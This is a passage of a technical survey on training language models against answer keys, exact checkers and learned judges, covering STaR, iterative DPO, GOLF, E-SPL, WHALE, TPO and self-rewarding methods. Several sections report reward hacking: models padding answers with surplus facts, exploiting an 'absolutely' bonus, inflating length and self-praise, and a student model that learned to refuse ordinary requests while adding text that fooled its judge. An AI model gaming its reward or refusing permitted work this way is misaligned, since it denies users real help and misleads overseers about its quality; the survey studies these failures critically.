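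Agrawal and colleagues suggest adding human graders' written explanations to the training examples, so that the optimiser can learn from them even when no program can identify what went wrong. They didn't test this on a task without an answer key.

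## Training runs scored by answer keys and exact checkers

Unlike prompt search, training on the outputs that score well changes a model's weights, so each round builds on what the previous one found. This works best with answer keys and exact checkers, because they rarely accept a wrong answer. But they can accept a right answer reached by bad reasoning, and they can't reward a solution that the model never writes.

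### Keeping the thoughts that reach the right answer

STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, needs questions and their correct answers but no worked solutions for most of them. *STaR* (2022) describes a loop of four steps:

1. Show the model a few worked examples, then have it write a thought and an answer for every question.
2. Keep the thoughts whose answers match the key.
3. For each question the model got wrong, give it the correct answer as a hint and ask for a thought that leads there.
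4. Fine-tune the model on both sets of thoughts, and repeat.

The training objective, which *Generative Reward Models* (2024) spells out for the thoughts kept in step 2, is ordinary fine-tuning:

$$L = -\,\text{average of } \log p(\text{thought}, \text{answer} \mid \text{question})$$

The loss falls when the whole thought becomes more probable, whatever the thought contains.

According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), the gains were comparable to those from fine-tuning a model 30 times larger. But the loop only works if the model starts with some skill, and GPT-2 had too little even for arithmetic. ReST-EM, a later method from Google, drops the hints, samples many solutions per question and starts each round's fine-tuning from the original model, which limits how far the weights drift.

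### How a right answer can reward a wrong thought

Let $q$ be the share of thoughts that reason soundly and reach the right answer, and $g$ the chance that an unsound thought lands on the right answer anyway. The unsound share of the accepted thoughts is then

$$\frac{(1-q)\,g}{q + (1-q)\,g}$$

The table works this out for unsound thoughts that guess at random.

| Type of answer | Chance of a lucky guess | Unsound share if half of all thoughts are sound | Unsound share if a tenth are sound |
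|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1/2 | 33% | 82% |
| Five options | 1/5 | 17% | 64% |
| Whole number from 0 to 999 | 1/1000 | 0.1% | 0.9% |

On hard yes-or-no questions, most of the training data would be bad reasoning. *STaR* reports this weakness and leaves open how to filter out the bad reasoning. Hints probably make the problem worse, since a model that knows the answer can work backwards to a justification.

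Numerical answers help a lot, but less than the table suggests, because real mistakes aren't random guesses. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, print a solution to a problem about the second smallest composite number with a certain property. The model shows that prime factors above 101 work, writes that it still has to check the smaller primes, and then excludes them without argument. Its answer, 103 × 107 = 11,021, is correct, so an answer key would reward the whole solution, including the unsupported step.

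### Accuracy round by round

STaR also throws away whatever the model's failures could teach. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, kept the failures and trained on pairs. In each round, Llama-2-70B-Chat wrote 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 grade-school word problems. The team paired solutions that reached the right answer with solutions that didn't, ten pairs per problem, and trained with the DPO loss from the first section plus one extra term:

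$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log p_{\text{now}}(\text{better})}{\text{length of better}}$$

The new model then wrote the solutions for the next round.

| Round | Test accuracy | Gain (points) | Share of remaining errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.6% | – | – |
| 1 | 73.1% | 17.5 | 39% |
| 2 | 78.0% | 4.9 | 18% |
| 3 | 81.1% | 3.1 | 14% |
| 4 | 81.6% | 0.5 | 3% |

Two thirds of the total gain came in the first round, and by the fourth the gains had almost stopped. Pang and colleagues suggest that the fixed set of questions probably limited them. Useful pairs also become scarcer as the model improves, because a question with no wrong solutions yields no pair. They raised the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.3 for the last two rounds, hoping to get enough wrong solutions.

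Repeating the loop helped beyond supplying more data, since two ordinary rounds reached 78.0% while one round with twice as many pairs reached 74.8%. Using the rejected solutions in training also mattered. One round of STaR-style fine-tuning on the accepted solutions alone reached only 65.2%, and it made the rejected solutions more probable along with the accepted ones. Plain DPO reached 61.8%. It widened the gap between better and worse solutions but made both less probable. The extra term in the loss prevents this by rewarding the better solution directly.

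Pang and colleagues added the human-written solution to each question's set of winners, so the model didn't learn only from its own solutions. Fine-tuning on the human solutions alone reached only 63.5%, so they can't explain most of the gain. The answer key still checked only final answers, so thoughts that reached the right answer by luck still counted as winners.

### Preferences between single steps

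One remedy is to compare steps instead of whole thoughts. Tree of Thoughts produces such comparisons as a by-product, because its search follows only some of the steps it proposes. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2024) turned these choices into training data in *Chain of Preference Optimization*. Their search sampled ten candidates for each next step and kept the best five partial solutions. After the search had selected a final path, they paired each step on it with every rejected alternative from the same point, labelling the step on the path as the better one.

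In the egg problem, suppose the model has written that 13 eggs remain after breakfast. One continuation subtracts four for the muffins, and another multiplies 13 by 2. If the final path includes the subtraction, DPO makes that step more probable than the multiplication after the same opening. Comparing whole thoughts can't isolate the mistake in this way.

But the method doesn't use an answer key. The model itself rates each partial solution as "likely" or "impossible" to help, and those ratings guide the search. A model that overlooks the muffins could put the multiplication on the final path and train itself to avoid the correct step. Across seven datasets and three small models, average accuracy rose by 4.3%. The trained models roughly matched full tree search, which took more than 50 times as long per question. These results are stronger evidence that training can reduce the time search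 takes than that step preferences fix bad reasoning.

### Learning from corrected attempts

Another way to use failures is to train on corrections. SCoRe, a 2024 method from Google DeepMind, has a model answer a question twice in a row and scores the attempts against an answer key. The second attempt earns a bonus if it corrects a wrong first one. Without the bonus, a model can score equally well by getting the first answer right and repeating it, without learning to correct mistakes.

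As the first section explained, a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a question on which every attempt fails. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes GOLF, a method that adds written criticism. GOLF puts the failed attempts and a critique of each into a new prompt, and the model writes corrected versions. If a group has no successes and one of the corrections is right, that correction replaces a failed attempt. In a group of eight, the version of GRPO used here then gives the correction an advantage of 1 − 1/8 = 0.875 and each remaining failure −0.125, so the model can learn from the question.

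The model wrote the correction with the critiques in its prompt, but training makes the model more likely to produce that correction from the question alone. STaR's hints work the same way. The resemblance is close in mathematics, because GOLF's critic was given the correct answer.

| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.0% | 19.6% | 61.3% |
| GRPO | 55.1% | 38.0% | 78.6% |
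| GRPO with critiques of single attempts | 55.5% | 37.9% | 77.6% |
| GOLF | 58.5% | 41.7% | 80.7% |

GOLF's lead over GRPO on each AIME test is about one problem out of 30. The lead is probably real, because the smaller Qwen3-4B also did better with GOLF on all three tests. But most of the improvement came from ordinary training on right and wrong answers.

A checker that lists specific errors can supply criticism without revealing an answer. *FBOS-RL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses rule-based programs to list the errors in a travel plan or a formal proof written in Lean. The model revises each attempt using this feedback. Training then teaches it to produce the good revisions without feedback and to use feedback better. With the same number of rollouts, 68.7% of Llama-3.1-8B's travel plans met every requirement, compared with 65.2% after training with GRPO. For Qwen3-14B, the figures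 were 87.4% and 84.2%. Before training, the two models scored 0.4% and 2.9%, respectively.

They also report that the Llama model, trained only on travel plans, gained 10.1 points on a graduate science test, a relative improvement of 77%. Those figures imply a rise from about 13% to 23%. The test has four options per question, so guessing would average 25%. The model probably learned to finish its answers in a readable form rather than any science.

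### Evolving the prompt while training the weights

GEPA showed that written lessons in a prompt can rival weight training, which raises the question of whether the two work better together. E-SPL, the method in Zhang, Chen and Stadie's paper, runs both on the same rollouts:

1. Take three system prompts from a pool.
2. Have the model attempt each of ten problems five times under each prompt, and score the answers against a key.
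3. Update the weights with reinforcement learning. Compare each score only with the average for the same problem under the same prompt, so that the weights get no credit for a good prompt.
4. Rank the three prompts and update their ratings.
5. Give the winning prompt's rollouts to a frozen copy of the starting model. It compares right and wrong attempts at the same problem and proposes at most two edits per problem. Merge the edits into a new prompt and add it to the pool.

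In about a fifth of rounds, the frozen model also writes a prompt that combines the strengths of several others.

Raw scores from different rounds aren't comparable, because the problems and the weights keep changing. E-SPL therefore uses TrueSkill, a system for rating players from their match results. Each prompt has an estimated skill $\mu$ and an uncertainty $\sigma$, and the next round always includes the prompt with the highest $\mu + 2\sigma$. For a prompt with $\mu = 28$ and $\sigma = 2$, that value is 32. Its edited child inherits its $\mu$ but starts with $\sigma = \sqrt{2^2 + 1} \approx 2.24$, which raises the value to about 32.5, so the child gets tried first.

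The team tested the method on DeepSeek-V3.1 with three sets of competition problems. For the hardest set, BeyondAIME, the team took the training problems from the easier AIME.

| Method | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.6% | 39.3% | 36.5% |
| Prompt evolution alone | 57.3% | 48.6% | 40.0% |
| GRPO alone | 56.3% | 50.0% | 38.8% |
| GRPO alone, as many rollouts as E-SPL | – | 50.5% | 39.2% |
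| E-SPL | 60.6% | 52.7% | 45.1% |

On BeyondAIME, prompt evolution alone gained 3.5 points, GRPO alone gained 2.3, and the combination gained 8.6, more than the sum of the two. On the other two tests, the combination gained less than the sum, so the gains from the two methods partly overlapped. The order of the two methods also matters a little. Evolving prompts first and then training reached 58.1% on AIME 2025.

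The jump from 38.8% to 45.1% slightly overstates E-SPL's advantage, because E-SPL used three times as many rollouts as that baseline and 45.1% is the better result of two variants, the one without combined prompts. Three runs of E-SPL averaged 44.8%, against 39.2% for a single GRPO run with equal rollouts, which is still a substantial lead. On HMMT, the lead over the matched baseline is 2.2 points with the better variant and 1.1 with the other, which could easily be noise.

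The comparison has a more fundamental limitation, which also applied to GEPA. The frozen model sees the correct answers when it writes its lessons, while GRPO gets only a score. Part of E-SPL's advantage may come from this extra information rather than from having two places to store what it learns.

One advantage of the prompts is that people can read them. One evolved rule gives a formula for the largest number that always divides a certain kind of product. For the product of four consecutive whole numbers, the formula gives 12, but the right answer is 24. Zhang, Chen and Stadie found the error by reading the prompt and wrote a corrected version. The rule had survived because it often helped, just as a flawed thought survives when it leads to the right answer.

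### Alternating training with a search over code

In *WHALE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) use "harness" to mean a model's prompt and the surrounding code that controls which tools it can use, how much of a document it sees and when it has to stop. They alternate between training the weights with the harness fixed and searching for a better harness with the weights fixed. The training step fine-tunes the model on its own accepted rollouts, much like STaR without the hints. In the search step, Claude Opus 4.7 reads logs of earlier attempts and writes three new harnesses at a time, and the system keeps whichever scores best on 256 training problems.

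The table gives accuracy for small Qwen3.5 models. Fast-Slow Training is another 2026 method that adapts weights and prompts together. Kim and colleagues ran a modified version with WHALE's training and search steps, so its row measures the value of searching over code as well as prompts and is weak evidence about the original method.

| Method | Questions with a search tool | Mathematics | Chess puzzles |
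|---|---|---|---|
| Harness search alone | 38.3% | 0.4% | 19.8% |
| Weight training alone | 38.3% | 15.4% | 22.2% |
| Modified Fast-Slow Training | 35.3% | 17.9% | 25.7% |
| WHALE | 48.3% | 24.8% | 29.8% |

In mathematics, harness search achieved almost nothing by itself. The 2-billion-parameter model hit the length limit on 96% of its responses, so it rarely gave a final answer, and no instruction or turn limit fixed this. Weight training cut that share to 31%. Harness search also became useful after brief training. In WHALE's first cycle, 4,608 search rollouts raised the share of responses with a readable final answer from 0.8% to 4.4%, while search alone used ten times as many rollouts to raise it from zero to 0.6%.

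That supports the claim that changing the weights can make gains from search possible, but much of what the model learned was to finish in time. Han and Kim's prompt-search trial had a similar problem with responses that hit the length limit. On questions with a search tool, the harness was the main obstacle, partly because the original harness returned a single passage of at most 200 tokens. Better harness code raised the share of attempts that found a document containing the answer from 27% to 61%.

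Long phases worked badly. Completing all the training and then all the search reached 15.6% in mathematics, barely above training alone, although the harness's score on its training problems kept rising. Very short phases could also fail. In one mathematics run with only two search steps per cycle, the search selected a harness that had scored well by luck, the model adapted to it, and the team had to stop the run.

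All of WHALE's headline figures are too high by some unknown amount, because the algorithm returns the combination of weights and harness that scores best on the test set. The mathematics test has 60 problems with eight attempts at each. At 25% accuracy, chance alone gives a score based on 480 attempts a standard deviation of up to

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{480}} \approx 0.020$$

or 2 points. If a run produced 20 equally good checkpoints, the best would score up to 1.87 × 2.0, or 3.7 points, above its true accuracy. This is the selection bias from prompt search again, except that here no untouched questions remain to expose it.

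The baselines also report their best test scores, which makes the comparison fairer. In mathematics, luck of this size can't account for WHALE's 9.4-point lead over weight training or the full spread between its fixed schedules, which scored from 16.7% to 28.3%. But it could account for smaller differences, such as 28.3% against 24.8% for two schedules that differed only in the length of the training phase. Reporting the best test score isn't unusual, since the travel-planning results above are also the highest scores on the evaluation set. Pang and colleagues avoided the problem by using 1,000 held-out training questions to choose checkpoints.

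### New ability or sharpening?

Higher accuracy after training doesn't show that a model can solve anything new, because training can make it more reliable on some questions while narrowing the range it can solve. Suppose a model answers question A correctly half the time and question B 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 95% and zero. Average pass@1 rises from 26% to 47.5%. But the original model had a 92% chance of solving B at least once in 128 attempts, so average pass@128 falls from 96% to 50%.

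Yue and colleagues reported this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts at each, but the original models caught up and overtook them when given enough attempts. On this view, training with right-or-wrong rewards mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do.

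*ProRL* (2025), the main reply, argued that earlier runs were too short and too narrow. After much longer training on a wider range of tasks, its model solved some problems that the original had failed in every attempt. Longer training may help by giving the model more chances to find and learn from rare successes. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight attempts has a 0.8% chance of containing a success. Over 100 such groups, the chance of at least one success rises to 55%, and a lone success in a group gets a large positive advantage. Practice on easier problems may also raise the initial success rate.

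Pass@k is an imperfect measure for settling this dispute. With 128 random guesses at a whole number from 0 to 999, the chance of hitting the right answer is 12%, so some of the successes an original model reaches only after many attempts may be luck. Formatting problems can also make pass@k understate a model's ability. A model that never finishes its answers has a pass@k near zero however well it reasons, so teaching it to be brief would look like new ability.

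In Pang and colleagues' experiment, a single answer after one round of training was right 73.1% of the time, compared with 70.7% for a majority vote over 32 answers from the starting model. Training had therefore done more than make the model's most common answers more frequent. The starting model may still have produced the right answers occasionally, but the experiment didn't measure pass@k, which would show whether it did.

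In 2026, Huang, Cheng and colleagues found that GOLF scored higher on AIME 2025 and AMC 2023 than both the original Qwen3-8B and the GRPO version at every number of attempts from 1 to 128, and that its advantage grew with more attempts. This is good evidence that training can widen the range of problems a model solves within a realistic number of attempts. But GOLF's critiques drew on the correct answers, so the result shows what outside information can add and leaves open how much a score alone can do. Sharpening still looks like the better description of short runs with only right-or-wrong rewards, but it is probably too pessimistic for longer runs or runs with richer feedback.

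### When an exact reward fails to help

Training can fail to improve a model even when the checker is perfect. In *Procedure without Judgment*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to explain why a security policy had allowed or blocked a request. The model had to find a minimal set of facts that forced the decision. It had thirty turns to try altered requests or ask whether a given set of facts was enough. A program computed every correct explanation, so the scores contained no errors.

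The checker made no errors, but the first reward still led to reward hacking because it gave too much partial credit for surplus facts. When the only correct explanation of a decision consisted of three facts, naming exactly those three earned 1.0, adding a needless fourth earned about 0.76, and leaving one out earned about 0.47. The reward therefore favored including facts that might not be needed. Within 25 training steps, the reward had risen slightly, but the share of exact answers had fallen from 58% to 33% and the average number of surplus facts had grown from 0.5 to 2.

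Arunkumar and colleagues then trained two separately prepared copies of the model with identical settings, using a corrected reward that gave half its weight to the exact answer and penalized each surplus fact. On 64 new cases, one copy's accuracy rose from 53% to 56% and the other's fell to 6%. The rise amounts to two cases (p = 0.80), so the results are better described as one run with no clear effect and one collapse than as accuracy moving in opposite directions, which is how the researchers describe them. During training, the better run had shown a much larger gain, from 63% to 83% on 24 monitoring cases.

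The same base model could learn the task from demonstrations. It reached 92% after fine-tuning on 2,000 examples of a simple algorithm that drops one fact at a time and checks whether the rest are enough. After reinforcement learning, the first copy stopped trying altered requests and spent all thirty turns asking whether sets of facts were enough, much as the algorithm does, but it didn't learn which set to ask about next. In the copy that collapsed, the reward fell along with accuracy, so reward hacking can't explain the failure. Two runs of a small model, at 25 steps each, can't show how often training collapses, but they are a reason not to trust a single successful run.

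## Training runs scored by a learned judge

Cover letters and poems have no answer key, so developers who train models on such tasks usually rely on a learned judge. The score is then one model's judgment, and developers often use a second model's judgment to decide whether the training worked.

### Training thoughts through their responses

*Thinking LLMs* (2024) introduced Thought Preference Optimization, or TPO, to test whether thinking first helps with ordinary requests as well as with mathematics. It started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that normally answers directly. Each round had five steps:

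1. Take 5,000 new instructions and add a thought prompt. A generic version asks the model to write down its thought process before responding. A specific version asks for a draft and an evaluation of the draft, followed by a final response.
2. Sample eight outputs per instruction and separate each thought from its response.
3. Show the judge only the responses.
4. Adjust the scores for length, then pair the highest-scoring output with the lowest.
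5. Put the thoughts back and train on the full outputs with the DPO loss.

The new model then wrote the outputs for the next round, and the process ran for up to four rounds. In one test, the extra loss term that Pang and colleagues had used for mathematics made no noticeable difference.

The length adjustment in step 4 is

$$s_i \leftarrow N(s_i) - \rho\,N(l_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is a response's score and $l_i$ is its length. $N$ standardises both within the group of eight, as GRPO does with scores, and $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\rho = 0.5$, a response that scores 1.5 standard deviations above average but is two standard deviations longer than average ends up at 0.5, below a response of average length that scores 1.0.

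Hiding the thoughts solves a practical problem. Judges learn from people's preferences between responses, and almost nobody has labelled thoughts as good or bad. In TPO the response stands in for the missing label. Training favours a thought $z$ according to the average score of the responses $y$ that follow it:

$$V(z) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,s(y) \mid z\,]$$

If planning the imagery first tends to produce a higher-scoring poem, thoughts that contain such plans will more often come with the winning output. The thought itself also can't directly affect the judge's score.

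Using a later method, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) found in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* that the average over seven benchmarks fell from 42.1 to 36.4 when the judge scored the thought as well as the response. They suggest that a judge trained on responses is poorly calibrated for thoughts.

The drawback is that nothing checks whether a thought is true or whether the response follows from it. In one example from *Thinking LLMs*, a user asks which dog breed is smallest. The thought includes a draft answer giving the Chihuahua's average height as 15 to 23 centimetres, followed by the idea of adding interesting facts to make the response more engaging. The final response repeats that range, then presents "a mere" 25 centimetres as remarkably small for exceptional dogs, although it is above the average range.

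### What four rounds achieved

The main tests were AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, in which a GPT-4 model compares responses with those of a reference model. Arena-Hard uses harder requests, and the AlpacaEval figures include a correction meant to remove the effect of response length. A baseline went through the same training without thoughts. The two training judges were ArmoRM, a small reward model that scores single responses, and Self-Taught Evaluator (STE), a 70-billion-parameter language model that compares pairs of responses.

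| Test, training judge | Thoughts | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, ArmoRM | No | 24.9 | 37.6 | 41.1 | 45.2 | 48.4 |
| AlpacaEval, ArmoRM | Yes | 16.4 | 31.0 | 44.9 | 52.5 | 50.8 |
| AlpacaEval, STE | No | 24.9 | 34.8 | 40.3 | 43.6 | 42.6 |
| AlpacaEval, STE | Yes | 17.3 | 32.0 | 40.2 | 47.6 | 46.8 |
| Arena-Hard, ArmoRM | No | 20.6 | 29.9 | 33.0 | 31.7 | 32.2 |
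| Arena-Hard, ArmoRM | Yes | 12.4 | 26.6 | 33.2 | 33.7 | 37.3 |
| Arena-Hard, STE | No | 20.6 | 29.6 | 32.5 | 33.1 | 33.2 |
| Arena-Hard, STE | Yes | 14.1 | 24.0 | 30.6 | 27.2 | 24.3 |

Asking the untrained model for thoughts lowered its AlpacaEval score from 24.9 to 17.3 with the generic prompt and to 16.4 with the specific prompt, which was used in the ArmoRM rows. Bhaskar and colleagues later saw a similar drop in a much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, from 42.0 to 21.8. So the gains came from training the thoughts, since adding them without training made the responses worse.

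The headline result, 52.5 against 48.4, compares the best round of each run. In round four, the lead was only 2.4 points. Still, by round four, the runs with thoughts scored higher on AlpacaEval than those without in all four set-ups that *Thinking LLMs* reports.

Thoughts did less well on Arena-Hard, where they were ahead in only one of the four set-ups by round four. With STE as the judge, the Arena-Hard score fell from 30.6 in round two to 24.3 in round four, while the AlpacaEval score rose from 40.2 to 46.8. A run with the same instructions and thought prompt but ArmoRM as the judge fell only from 31.0 to 30.1 on Arena-Hard over those rounds, so the choice of judge probably explains most of the drop under STE.

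### Mathematics as an outside check

Grade-school word problems have an answer key, so scoring them doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. With the usual prompt, the thinking model solved 77.1% of them before training. After four rounds of training, it solved 78.2% and 78.5% in the two runs with generic thoughts, but only 70.6% in the run with specific thoughts, which had the best chat scores.

Accuracy fell much further when the prompt asked for only the final number, from 57.2% to between 10.2% and 43.4% with thoughts, and from 69.7% to 51.3% in a run without them. Before training, the model often wrote out the sums anyway (for example, "16 - 3 - 4 = 9"), so some of the drop may come from models learning to omit the working. A thinking model could have done the sums in its thought, but generic thoughts shrank by 61% over the four rounds, and thoughts on mathematics were among the shortest.

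Only 2.2% of the training instructions concerned mathematics, and *Thinking LLMs* suggests adding more mathematics and a judge that can check the answers. Bhaskar and colleagues later tried something similar, with half of the training on mathematics problems that had an answer key. Accuracy on a harder mathematics test rose from 19.4% to 24.0%, but the AlpacaEval score fell from 52.3 to 39.0, partly because chat got only half the training steps.

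In comparisons by topic, the model judges consistently rated TPO above the baseline on mathematics, even though scoring against the answer key showed no clear gain. Rankings of other topics varied widely between judges, so these comparisons are weak evidence about where thinking helps.

### The model as its own judge

TPO took its training loop from an earlier line of work in which the model being trained also judged its own responses. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written responses and 1,630 examples of judging. The model then wrote four responses to each new prompt and scored each response three times, on a scale up to 5. DPO trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring response to the lowest-scoring one. They hoped the model would get better at judging as its responses improved, because judging was just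 another task for the same model.

Over two rounds of this training, the model's agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 80.4% and then 81.7%. Its AlpacaEval win rate, not corrected for length, rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%. The average response also grew, from 1,092 characters to 1,552 and then 2,552, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this may have contributed to the higher win rate. Mathematics and logical reasoning improved little, and the researchers expected the gains to level off eventually.

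*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tried to delay that point by training the judge directly. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote responses, judged them, and then compared pairs of its own judgements to decide which was more accurate. Its judging was trained with DPO on the preferred judgements, and its responses were trained using the scores, as before.

| AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
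|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Rewarding with length control | 25.5% | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Meta-Rewarding | 25.5% | 27.9% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 39.4% |

The extra layer improved the responses but developed biases. At first, the model chose the judgement with the higher score 63% of the time. After one round it did so 98% of the time, and when the scores were equal it usually chose whichever judgement came first. The judge's average score for the same kind of response rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to separate good responses from better ones. The team stopped training the judge after two rounds because of these problems. The early improvement in agreement with human rankings did not last.

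A second cause of stalling appears in Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*. As a model improves, even its worst response gets better, so winners and losers become alike. In their Self-Rewarding run, the difference in quality between the two shrank ninefold. DPO learns from the contrast

$$\nabla \log p(\text{better}) - \nabla \log p(\text{worse})$$

which tends to zero as the two responses converge inside the network.

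The remedy is to take many of the losing responses from the starting model and to train a temporary model one step ahead, whose responses become the winners when they score higher. With similar compute, two rounds of this brought Llama-3.1-8B to 29.4% on AlpacaEval, against 19.7% for four rounds of Self-Rewarding. Using old responses as losers keeps them clearly different from the winners, but part of that difference may be style. GPT-4o also helped select the examples used to train the model to judge, and the closely related GPT-4o-mini was used to measure the shrinking quality gap.

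*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge single steps of reasoning by comparing them, because earlier self-rewarding methods did poorly in mathematics. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers theoretical guarantees, but its reward is the probability that the model gives to its own response. Its theory therefore describes sharpening and doesn't cover a model that writes judgments and misses some kinds of error.

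### Length and its control

Judges often prefer longer responses, and DPO can amplify this preference. In the DPO loss, $g(y)$ sums the changes in log-probability over all tokens. If training makes every token 1% more likely, $g$ is about 1 for a response of 100 tokens and about 3 for a response of 300. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small language model, therefore divides $g$ by the number of tokens, which gives about 0.01 for both responses.

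*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* controls length when it selects preference pairs. It treats all scores in a top tier as equal, then picks the shortest response in that tier as the winner and the longest response near the bottom as the loser. If scores run from 3 to 5 and the tier covers 40% of the range, any response scoring at least 4.2 can be the winner. In the fourth round of the Self-Rewarding comparison, responses were 12% shorter with strong length control than with none. The raw win rate fell from 36.1% to 32.0%, while the length-corrected win rate rose from 34.7% to 35.8%, so the test judge was clearly rewarding length too.

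Another option is to remove the bias from the reward model before training the student. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports that this gave a better win rate and tighter length control than a length-controlled form of DPO.

A learned judge can also favor shorter responses. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), a judge of conversational style preferred the shorter response in 68% of pairs, and in one training run the median response shrank from 237 characters to 75. Training on pairs of nearly equal length still made the model terser, because a colloquial style tends to be brief. Adding a little ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses raised the median to 213 characters and kept the style.

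Correcting the final score for length only partly solves the problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that one model's corrected AlpacaEval score ranged from 23% to 29% depending on whether it was told to write shorter or longer responses. That range is wider than TPO's lead of about four points. After one round, TPO's responses to the training prompts averaged 1,431 characters with specific thoughts, while the baseline's averaged 2,787, so the comparison depends heavily on an imperfect correction. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) gives an example of the correction lowering a score. Training on GPT-4o's preferences made responses about 200 characters longer, which probably explains the trained model's low result on AlpacaEval.

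### Successors that use reinforcement learning

Bhaskar and colleagues kept TPO's hidden thoughts but trained with GRPO on fresh samples instead of DPO on batches of pairs. Most of their models first learned the format from about 6,000 examples of thoughts simulated by Gemini 2.5 Flash. A reward model then scored the responses, but not the thoughts, for about 7,500 real user requests. Thinking models beat matched models without thoughts by 3 to 8 points in their average score over three chat benchmarks. When the two methods were compared directly on Llama-3.1-8B, the new method averaged 35.4 and TPO averaged 27.0.

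The table separates tests scored by a model from tests scored by a program or an answer key. Scores on WildBench, a chat benchmark, range from −100 to 100.

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Original | Fine-tuned on thoughts | GRPO with thoughts | GRPO without thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench (model) | −7.0 | 14.3 | 50.4 | 42.0 |
| AlpacaEval (model) | 32.1 | 34.5 | 58.7 | 45.6 |
| IFEval, simple rules (program) | 75.6 | 72.3 | 57.1 | 61.2 |
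| IFBench, precise instructions (program) | 23.8 | 24.8 | 22.1 | 21.1 |
| General knowledge (key) | 70.0 | 70.6 | 70.0 | 71.7 |
| Mathematics (key) | 45.2 | 40.6 | 45.2 | 50.6 |

The large gains are all in the rows that a model scored. The trained model got much worse at following simple rules, such as not using commas. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute this to the reward model, which has trouble detecting whether a response obeys such rules. The chat gains can still be real, since tone and organisation matter to users and no program can score them. But it would be misleading to describe the trained model as better at following instructions.

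The results depended heavily on the judge. The thinking version of Llama-3.1-8B averaged only 14.8 on the chat benchmarks with ArmoRM, the reward model behind TPO's best result, compared with 35.4 with the standard reward model and 39.0 with a newer one. Thinking helped with all three reward models. Even with the newer one, the score on general knowledge still fell from 61.1 before GRPO to 47.7 after it.

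Thinking can also help a model find a flaw in its judge. When the team added a bonus for any response containing the word "absolutely", 96% of the thinking model's responses contained it by step 70, compared with 19% of the other model's. The other model caught up by step 100. With the normal reward, both models' responses grew by about 170 words. The thinking model added fewer bullet points but more self-praise and more closing questions that invite another message. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues more generally that correcting one of a judge's biases can redirect training towards the others.

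### When the training judge and the test judge agree

Suppose a training judge's score is the sum of three independent, normally distributed parts, each with a standard deviation of 1: true quality, a bias shared with the test judge, and a bias of its own. A response that scores one standard deviation (1.73 points) above average is, on average, 0.58 points higher on each part. The test judge's score includes only the first two parts, so it rises by 1.15 points, twice the gain in quality.

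Comparing the model with a baseline trained against the same judge removes some of this error, because the preferences shared by the training and test judges raise the baseline's score too. But the comparison can't show whether thinking improved the responses or only made the model better at satisfying those preferences. In the comparisons by topic in *Thinking LLMs*, TPO did better when STE was both the training judge and the test judge, which hints at this problem.

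In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality. They trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, then used those judges to train student models. When the judges scored without reasoning first, the students eventually earned close to the maximum of 9 from the training judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Using a larger judge delayed this but did not prevent it.

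Judges that had learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning did not solve the problem. Their students scored highly with gpt-oss-120b too, but one, based on Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to refuse ordinary requests and add text that misled the judge into approving the refusal. The team found this consistently in the 100 outputs they inspected. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, this student scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of a newer version of Arena-Hard, above Gemini 2.5's 85.2%. GPT-4.1 had no part in the training, though it comes from the same company as gpt-oss-120b.

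When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges on gpt-oss-120b's scores but not its reasoning, the students' tricks no longer fooled gpt-oss-120b. Yet the smaller judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed set of responses almost equally well either way, scoring 85.1 against 85.9 out of 100. The fixed tests developers usually use to compare judges can therefore miss this difference. *Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2025), for example, trained a judge to think before its verdict, which raised accuracy on RewardBench, a test made of fixed pairs, from the starting model's 86.5% to 90.5%. A high score there doesn't show what a student will learn once it starts searching for responses the judge overrates.

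People could judge the test responses instead, but the human checks in these studies are small. Yuan and colleagues blindly judged responses to 50 instructions themselves, and models from later rounds did better. In a blind ranking on 50 prompts, Bhaskar and colleagues' thinking model beat its counterpart without thoughts 31 times (62%). If the two models were equally likely to win each comparison, the thinking model would still win at least 31 times about 6% of the time.

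## Long runs that track errors and diversity over many rounds

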